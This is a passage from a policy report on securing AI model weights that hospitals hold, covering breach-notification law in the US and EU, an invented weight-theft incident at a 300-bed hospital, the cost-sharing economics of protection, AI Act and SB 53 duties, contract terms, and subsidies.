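The American deadlines below come from HIPAA. In Europe, a hospital may have to report the same incident under both the GDPR and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers most medium-sized and large health care providers.

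| Law | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Affected patients | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| HIPAA, 500 or more people | US health department | The same |
| HIPAA, more than 500 residents of one state | Prominent local media | The same |
| HIPAA, fewer than 500 people | US health department | 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery |
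| HIPAA, breach at a vendor | The vendor tells the hospital | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after the vendor's discovery |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR, high risk to people | Affected people | Without undue delay |
| NIS2, significant incident | National response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |

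State laws and contracts can set shorter deadlines. California, for example, gives licensed hospitals 15 business days to notify patients and the state.

HIPAA's deadline for reporting a breach is counted from when the organization discovers the breach or would have done so with reasonable care, which can be long after the theft. On August 12, 2026, someone copied files on patients and trainee doctors from the hospital company HCA Healthcare. Bruce (2026), in *HCA data breach hits more than 15,000 people*, reported the theft on November 2, 82 days later. The gap alone doesn't show that the company missed a deadline.

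The European rules may soon become looser. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would lengthen deadlines and reconsider which breaches organizations must report, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that no duty has changed yet. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states also want each country to have its own entry point for reports instead of a single European one. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament settles its position, probably in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Hospitals should keep planning for the current reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours.

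A theft of weights that contain no personal data triggers neither HIPAA nor the GDPR. It could still count as a significant incident under NIS2 if it can cause considerable damage to others, such as the supplier. If a stolen adapter was trained on patients' letters and contains identifiable patient information, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital will find this hard to show if it never tested how much the adapter reveals.

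### What nobody can undo

Once a thief has a readable copy of the weights, the supplier can ask websites to remove them, sue anyone who sells them, and refuse the thief updates and support. None of this stops someone from running a copy on a private machine.

The supplier and the hospital can limit some later harm. Thieves who have the X-ray model can search it for image changes that hide a tumor, so the supplier should retrain the model and replace it at every hospital. Retraining may not remove every weakness, because similar models often share weaknesses. The hospital can retire an exposed adapter and train the next one on fewer letters, but this protects only the patients whose letters are left out.

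### An invented incident

Suppose that at 1:52 a.m. on Saturday, March 6, an outside monitoring company sees a new administrator account on the AI server of the 300-bed U.S. hospital. Someone created it with a maintenance contractor's password. An analyst calls the hospital's IT technician at 2:05. The technician has written permission to act alone, and at 2:20 she disconnects the AI server and the X-ray machine, which the contractor also maintains. She then phones the night radiologist, who starts sorting urgent cases by hand.

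By 6 a.m. she has copied the memory and logs of both machines. The AI server normally sends under 50 megabytes a night. Between 1:30 and 2:20 it sent 1.1 gigabytes to an office computer, which forwarded the data to an address abroad. She disconnects that computer too. The audit log lists two opened files, the 200-megabyte adapter and the 800-megabyte prompt log. Together they would fit within the 1.1 gigabytes, so the hospital assumes that the thief has both. The 40-gigabyte chat model would not fit, and losing it wouldn't matter.

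The X-ray machine sent nothing unusual. At 9 a.m. the supplier confirms that the key server released the model key once that week, which matches a planned restart on Tuesday. The supplier still cancels the contractor's access at all the hospitals it supplies, and finds the same login attempt at two of them.

Over the next two weeks, staff find 2,300 patients in the prompt log. Testing the adapter takes longer because nobody at the hospital knows how to do it. An outside specialist can't rule out that the adapter repeats parts of the 12,000 letters. The hospital's lawyer advises notifying the 2,300 and also everyone whose letter the hospital used, since it can't show that the risk to the second group is low. The hospital sends the notification letters on April 2, ahead of HIPAA's May 5 deadline for telling patients, the health department and the local media. In the European Union, it would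 have owed an early warning by Sunday morning and fuller reports by Tuesday morning, long before it knew how many patients were affected.

The chat service returns on Wednesday from the offline copy, without the adapter, and doctors write discharge letters themselves until May. The speed limit on the server made no difference, because the stolen files were small. The alarm about the new account cut the theft short, but it went off after the thief had already been copying for 22 minutes.

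## Dividing duties and costs among suppliers, holders and governments

A hospital pays for the locks, passwords and monitoring around its AI server, but if a thief copies a supplier's closed weights from that server, most of the loss falls on others. The supplier loses its secret, and if the model is good at hacking, strangers may become victims. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities, and people tend to spend too little on preventing them.

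### Why a hospital would spend too little

Suppose a supplier installs a closed general-purpose model, still well ahead of public ones, at the 300-bed hospital. Better logging, a separate locked rack and someone to check both would cost $25,000 a year. These measures would cut the yearly chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.1 percent, so each year they are worth 0.2 percent of the loss from a theft. The losses below are assumptions.

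| Who bears the loss | Loss from a theft | Yearly value of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Supplier | $8 million | $16,000 |
| Public | $7 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $15.5 million | $31,000 |

The protection is worth more in total than the $25,000 it costs, but the hospital would gain only $1,000 from it, so a sensible finance director would refuse to pay. Even an ideal contract with the supplier wouldn't solve the problem, because the hospital and supplier together gain only $17,000. Someone acting for the public has to pay the remaining $8,000.

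Carelessness by other holders further reduces the value of protecting this hospital's copy. If 199 other copies each have the same 0.3 percent risk, the chance that at least one leaks within the year is again about 45 percent. Protecting this hospital's copy is then worth only about 55 percent as much to the supplier and the public as it would be if no other copy could leak.

Hospitals have their own reasons to protect the patient data on a server, and most measures that do so also protect the weights. The shortfall in protection is therefore mainly in measures that protect only the weights. But hospitals don't bear the full cost of losing patient data either. Saul Ewing reports that the testing company Ambry Genetics paid the US health department (HHS) $700,000 to settle a case over a phishing attack that may have exposed the data of 225,370 people. That is about $3 per person, and the settlement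 came in September 2026, more than six years after the attack.

Lenders may put more pressure on hospitals than regulators do. *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch now links breaches to financial stress and credit ratings at vulnerable providers. A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, which gives managers a reason to invest in security but does the most harm to hospitals already short of money.

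### What the law requires

Four laws come closest to a duty to protect weights, apart from the GDPR, which applies if the weights count as personal data.

| Law | Who has the duty | Does it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Health care providers, insurers and vendors that handle patient data for them | Only if they contain patient information |
| NIS2 (EU) | Most medium-sized and large health care providers, among others | Yes, as data on the organization's systems |
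| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models | Yes, but mainly through a duty to publish security practices |

The HIPAA Security Rule doesn't mention AI models. Its official text, the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires a hospital to consider its size and capabilities, its technical infrastructure, the cost of each security measure and the risks to patient information, but not a supplier's loss. Encryption is "addressable", so a hospital that finds it unreasonable may record the reason and use an equivalent measure, if a reasonable one exists.

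The rule still protects weights indirectly, because it requires access controls and activity records on systems that hold patient information, including the AI server. An adapter that has memorized patient details falls under the rule directly. HHS took this view in its January 2025 proposal to revise the rule, where it treated patient information in AI training data and prediction models as protected.

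The proposed revision of the HIPAA Security Rule would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory in most cases. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) also lists proposed requirements for yearly penetration tests, a technology inventory, and written proof every 12 months that vendors have certain safeguards. HHS has moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the revision as a long-term action.

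The delay follows what the law firm Troutman (2026) calls widespread backlash. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of medical record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal demands encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The complaint is fair, because a hospital with two IT staff can't tell from that phrase what to buy. Most of the proposed measures are still worth adopting, because they overlap heavily with RAND's SL2.

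NIS2 is broader than HIPAA because it covers an organization's networks and the data stored on them, so it applies to a weights file even if the file contains no patient data. Organizations must also consider the social and economic impact of an incident when they choose their security measures, and this includes some of the harm to outsiders that HIPAA leaves out. Fines for large hospitals can reach €10 million or 2 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The directive doesn't cover most universities unless a member state chooses to include them.

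The EU AI Act deals with weights most directly, but it places the duty to protect them on the developer. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the act, mentions model theft and suggests securing the weights.

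Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for a register of every device and location with a copy of the weights. It also calls for strong encryption, a check at least every six months of who has access, and confidential computing where appropriate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, these commitments last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A copy of unpublished weights on a hospital's server therefore seems to remain the developer's responsibility.

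The code drops its security commitment for any model less capable than one people can already download. Open models trail closed ones by months, so many closed models will probably qualify for this exemption within a year or so of launch.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so inspectors are unlikely to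 visit hospitals.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they secure "unreleased model weights" and follow what they publish. The law doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers a closed copy at a customer's site. A theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report to California that a gang stole a model and quietly sold it.

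None of the four laws covers the university laboratory's biological design model, whose theft could do the most harm. The model holds no patient data, isn't general-purpose, and is far too small to meet California's threshold. The AI Act also exempts models that scientists develop and use solely for research. Unless another law applies, only the university's own rules and the conditions of its grants would require the laboratory to protect the weights.

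### When a holder becomes a provider

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, which use one. Nowak and colleagues defined the purpose of University Hospital Bonn's chat service narrowly, as text support for radiologists without autonomous clinical decisions. The hospital's compliance department concluded that the hospital is a deployer of the service, so it could concentrate on human oversight, staff training and labeling AI-generated text. That conclusion is the hospital's own and doesn't bind regulators.

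Fine-tuning can turn a holder into the provider of a general-purpose model, but rarely does. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a holder becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the holder can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies, which the law firm Freshfields gives as a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

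The 300-bed hospital's adapter is nowhere near the lower threshold. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If the 12,000 letters average 1,000 tokens and the software goes through them three times, it processes 36 million tokens. That takes about 1.5 × 10^19 operations for a model with 70 billion weights. The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 2,200 times as much.

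This test is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of computing used instead of the danger of the resulting model. A laboratory could train a public model on hazardous biological data with as little computing as the hospital used for its letters. The Commission's guidelines leave some room for such cases. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment of whether a model has changed significantly, in which the one-third figure is only a presumption. The guidelines are also not legally binding.

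A hospital can also become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model, by changing what it uses one for. The AI Act lists sorting emergency patients by urgency as a high-risk use. If the hospital used its general chat model for this, it would take on a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply, including testing, documentation and cybersecurity. Compliance staff should therefore approve each new use of the model as well as each new adapter.

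### Contract terms a small hospital can accept

When a supplier has a legal duty to protect closed weights but a hospital holds the copy, the contract has to set out what the hospital must do to protect it. Suppliers tend to ask for more in their first drafts than a small hospital can deliver.

| Term | What a supplier might demand | What a small hospital can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum controls | "State-of-the-art security" or SL3 | A list of named measures, with a date for each |
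| Audit | Unannounced visits and access to the whole network | One visit a year to the AI server, at the supplier's expense, and a copy of the latest break-in test |
| Copies | No backups | One encrypted backup, and a list of copies and administrators confirmed every six months |
| Key withdrawal | At any time and for any reason | Immediately after a suspected theft; otherwise with 30 days' notice |
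| Liability | All losses from a theft | A capped sum if the hospital failed to carry out a listed measure |
| Duration | As long as the hospital has the model | Extra measures end once an equally capable public model exists |

The key-withdrawal clause matters most to clinicians because, without a notice period, a supplier could switch off the X-ray model during a dispute over an unpaid bill. The supplier should also say how quickly it will restore service once the server is clean after a suspected theft.

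The hospital would need perhaps an hour to prepare the six-month list of copies and administrators, which gives a supplier that follows the EU code much of the information it needs for its register. The code also calls for background checks on the supplier's employees and contractors who could access the weights. This usually leaves out a hospital's administrators, so the supplier can ask the hospital to check them or use confidential computing instead.

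Unlimited liability would give the hospital a stronger incentive to protect the weights, but only up to the amount it can pay, and a small hospital probably can't pay for the supplier's $8 million loss. Trying to collect the full amount could also close an emergency room. A cap on liability avoids this but weakens the incentive. If the cap is $120,000, twice a yearly fee of $60,000, the $25,000 of protection saves the hospital only $240 a year in expected payments to the supplier.

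It works better for the supplier to pay for the extra measures directly, or to lower its fee for hospitals that have them. In the example, the supplier could contribute up to $16,000 a year without being worse off. It will pass some of this on in its prices, but then all its customers will share the cost and the measures will be put in place.

The supplier needs obligations too. If it can see patient information, for instance during remote maintenance, HIPAA requires a contract in which it agrees to follow the Security Rule and to report security incidents to the hospital. The hospital should also refuse liability for thefts through the supplier's own software or maintenance account. A small hospital has little power to insist on such terms alone, but a purchasing group that negotiates for a hundred small hospitals has enough.

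### Shared computing services

A regional center that runs models for many hospitals could afford security that none of them could afford alone. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least 24 people. At an assumed $150,000 per person, a team of 24 would cost $3.6 million a year, or $72,000 for each of 50 hospitals. That is still a lot for a rural hospital, but about half the cost of one full-time specialist.

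The existing public projects mostly serve researchers and have uncertain funding. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service that would probably belong to the University of California. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the plan is due by January 1, 2027, and that this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a National AI Research Resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot, which began in 2024, has relied heavily on computing time that agencies and companies contribute.

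A shared center would suit the university laboratory and its biological design model well. But if hospitals used it, one break-in could expose patient data from all 50, as with any central service. The center could reduce the damage by deleting prompts as soon as it has answered them, but a hospital whose contracts forbid outside processing still couldn't use it.

### Subsidies and free services

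Governments can also pay for security in hospitals. Germany's Hospital Future Act of 2020 provided up to €4.3 billion for digital projects and required hospitals to spend at least 15 percent of each grant on IT security. That minimum comes to about €340,000 for each of roughly 1,900 hospitals. In 2024, the Biden administration proposed $800 million to help about 2,000 American hospitals with few resources introduce basic protections, or about $400,000 per hospital, but Congress did not adopt the plan.

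These are one-time sums, but updates and monitoring are ongoing costs. $400,000 pays for one specialist at $150,000 a year for less than three years, and a larger employer may hire that person away sooner. Grants can also replace money that the hospital would have spent anyway. A smaller yearly payment toward a shared monitoring service would probably do more good. In the earlier example, $8,000 a year from the government would cover the costs that the hospital and supplier do not.

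Competition for grants can favor the institutions that need them least. In 2023 the US communications regulator, the FCC, proposed a three-year, $200 million cybersecurity program for schools and libraries. Applicants asked for $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the budget. A hospital with one IT employee would struggle to win a grant against that much competition, so a fixed payment to every hospital below a certain size would be fairer.

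The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has offered organizations free scans of the computers they expose to the internet. A scan could find a model server left open by mistake, but it can't detect a stolen password or a careless administrator. Somebody also has to read the results and fix any problems.

Free services can disappear as well. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center gave state and local bodies, including public hospitals, threat warnings and other help. Federal money helped pay for it until September 2025, after which the center moved to paid membership. Publishing good designs is less fragile because nobody can take back downloaded copies. Bonn's software is one example. The hospital also offers its staff training materials to other clinics on request, but each clinic still needs someone who can install and maintain the system.

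### Refusing to place weights at weak sites

A supplier can choose not to install its most capable models at sites that can't protect them. This removes the risk at those sites and costs the government nothing. But the hospitals with the least money then get the weakest tools, and their patients often have no other hospital nearby.

Refusing a medical model to hospitals with weak security can mean a large loss for patients. Suppose a closed X-ray model finds two more cancers a year at each hospital than the best public model does. Refusing it to 50 such hospitals for six months would delay about 50 diagnoses. Few people would accept those delays on the patients' behalf to avoid a roughly 7 percent chance that the weights leak during that time, since a leak would mostly harm the supplier.

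The case for refusal is stronger for a general-purpose model with new hacking abilities. A leak could harm many people outside the hospital, and the hospital doesn't need those abilities to write discharge letters. Refusal would also harm the hospital less, since a comparable open model will probably appear within months and an online service may be available at once. A supplier is right to refuse such a model to a site that relies on ordinary passwords and an unlocked storeroom.

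Suppliers have a commercial interest in refusing on-premises copies, because a customer they turn away may have to buy their online service. They should therefore publish the conditions for getting a copy and let an outside auditor decide whether a hospital meets them. When they refuse a hospital, they should also offer it something, such as online access at the same price or help putting the missing security measures in place.

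An online substitute doesn't help hospitals that have unreliable internet connections or aren't allowed to send their data out. The problem is worse in poorer countries, which may have neither a secure data center nor the money to rent one abroad. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing and data essential for the Global South. If suppliers set security conditions that only rich institutions can meet, and governments don't help others pay to meet them, institutions in poorer countries will have to depend on open weights.
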